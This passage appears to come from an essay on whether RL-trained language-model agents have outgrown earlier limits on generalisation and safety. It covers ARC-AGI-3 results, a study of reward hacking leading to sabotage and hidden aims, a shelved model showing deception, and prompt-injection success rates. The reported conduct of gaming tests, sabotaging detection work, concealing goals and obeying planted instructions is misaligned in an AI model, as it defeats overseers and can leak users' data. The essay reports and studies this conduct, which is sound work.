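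ARC Prize's figures for different levels of effort fit this. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it was between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort level from medium up. More thinking apparently helped much more when the model had to reconstruct its position from notes than when it still had its earlier reasoning. At maximum effort, the standard runs cost $26,098, compared with $17,332 with the adapter.

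But the harness cannot explain the whole gain. In the standard setup, the top score rose from 7.78% in July to 62.7% in September and 81.2% in December. The changes behind that rise were mostly inside the models or behind their makers' interfaces. A good harness can also partly make up for a weaker model, and vice versa, so the gain does not divide neatly between them. A good harness adds more than 70 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but it could add at most 37.3 to GPT-6 Astra's, which is already 62.7% in the standard setup.

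It is harder to tell how much of the improvement inside the models came from RL. The foundation notes that, as of March 2026, pretrained models without an extra reasoning step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, its first and easiest benchmark. The first models to do well on it were OpenAI's reasoning models, which the company had trained by RL to think at length before answering. This suggests that RL contributed something pretraining had not, at least when a model gets only one attempt at a problem. Yue and colleagues also found RL ahead under that condition.

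The StochasticGoose team's history supports the opposite view. By June 2026, the team at Tufa Labs had replaced its RL agent with a language model that plays by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize reports that the team attributed its gains to better base models and the ability to read images, and found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse. The team won the final competition in December with 72.56%, according to Faisal. An agent that learned each game from scratch had scored 0.25%, and the difference comes mostly from what the language model had learned before playing.

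*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent learns each game only by writing confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts into files. One submission also used weights trained by RL, but switched to them only after six of the nine hours allowed. Frieder credits the result to many choices in design, training and operation rather than to any single one.

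The gain may also have come from training on huge numbers of similar games generated by the companies, which would make it less impressive. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark, which suggests that the model was trained on a lot of data from those puzzles. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be too unlike the public ones for this to work well, but outsiders cannot check what the companies trained on. Even so, a model that learned from thousands of invented games and then mastered unfamiliar ones would have done what the agents in Procgen did, over a much wider range.

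The benchmark leaves out most of what makes safety and robustness hard. The game pauses while the player thinks, and the picture is always exact. The player can often undo a move and can restart a failed level. The score also doesn't account for anything like the safety of a person on the staff walkway.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Language models that learn to program have many opportunities for reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Their reward comes from automatic tests, and a program can sometimes make the tests report success without solving the problem.

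In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by RL on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected.

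At the same point in training, the model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. Ordinary training on conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

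One remedy was to state in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. The model then cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think the model had learned in pretraining to associate cheating with bad character in general, and that permission breaks this association. The experiment shows what can happen but not how often, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked the vulnerable tasks.

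This failure is not an intrinsic vulnerability in the 2022 survey's sense, because the reward was wrong. A perfect test would have left nothing to exploit. But nobody can write a perfect test for every programming task, and writing one gets harder as models take on work that is harder to check.

It also complicates the hope that better generalisation will make agents safer. The agents in CoinRun generalised so narrowly that a bad habit learned in one game stayed there. A language model associates cheating on a test with deceiving the people who run it, and what it learns in one setting can spread to many others. The good behaviour learned in conversations spread less far, which resembles Slutzky and colleagues' finding that safety rules carried over to new tasks less well than skill did.

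Such problems now affect which models companies release. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A safety gap clearly delayed deployment here, but the delay doesn't indicate a lack of ability, since the models before and after the cancelled one were among the strongest in the world at unfamiliar games.

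### When the disturbance is a sentence

Planted text can mislead an agent that reads email and web pages, much as altered pixels can mislead one that takes in images. The agent receives both its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and may act on the planted text instead of the user's instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. A single planted attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases when the attacker had ten tries, and in 63.0% with 100 tries. The other leading models in the comparison did worse.

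If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, and 100 attempts about 99% of the time. The measured figure for 100 attempts is much lower, so some situations must be harder to attack than others, but an attacker can choose the easy ones. These figures are a year old, and Anthropic's newer models may resist better. They are useful mainly for comparison with the older agents. Like KataGo, the tested model does well on average, but a patient attacker still succeeds.

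The consequences are also larger than they were for an Atari agent, which loses a point when it misreads a pixel. A language-model agent that obeys a planted sentence may send a company's files to a stranger if it has access to both the files and the internet. The usual protections, which resemble the fenced aisle and the watchdog, are to limit what the agent can reach and to ask a person before it does anything irreversible. They work, but they make the agent somewhat less useful.

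### What is left of the claim

The part of the argument about generalisation has aged worst. In 2022 it was reasonable to describe RL agents as specialists that failed when a coin moved. Systems that use RL as one stage of their training now learn unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, and Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Sutton and Sutskever would still object that these models do not keep learning as people do, and Epoch's test supports a modest version of that objection. But the objection is no longer about whether a system can handle anything new, only about how efficiently and durably it learns.

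Language models have improved quickly on unfamiliar tasks, while their safety and robustness have not kept pace. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 100% in about nine months, and in that period OpenAI shelved a model for failing alignment tests. If either gap prevented general ability, this progress should have stalled, so it is hard to see how either is a barrier to the abilities these models now have.

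The gaps could still slow the remaining progress. If models need practice in real jobs to improve at them, somebody has to let them do those jobs, with access to real files, customers and money. A company that cannot trust an agent with its accounts will not let it learn accounting on the job. This is the argument about accidents that stop an agent from learning, except that the agent stops learning because its employer loses patience, rather than because a robot is destroyed. The argument applies least to mathematics and programming, where a mistake in a closed environment does almost no harm, and models have advanced furthest in those fields.
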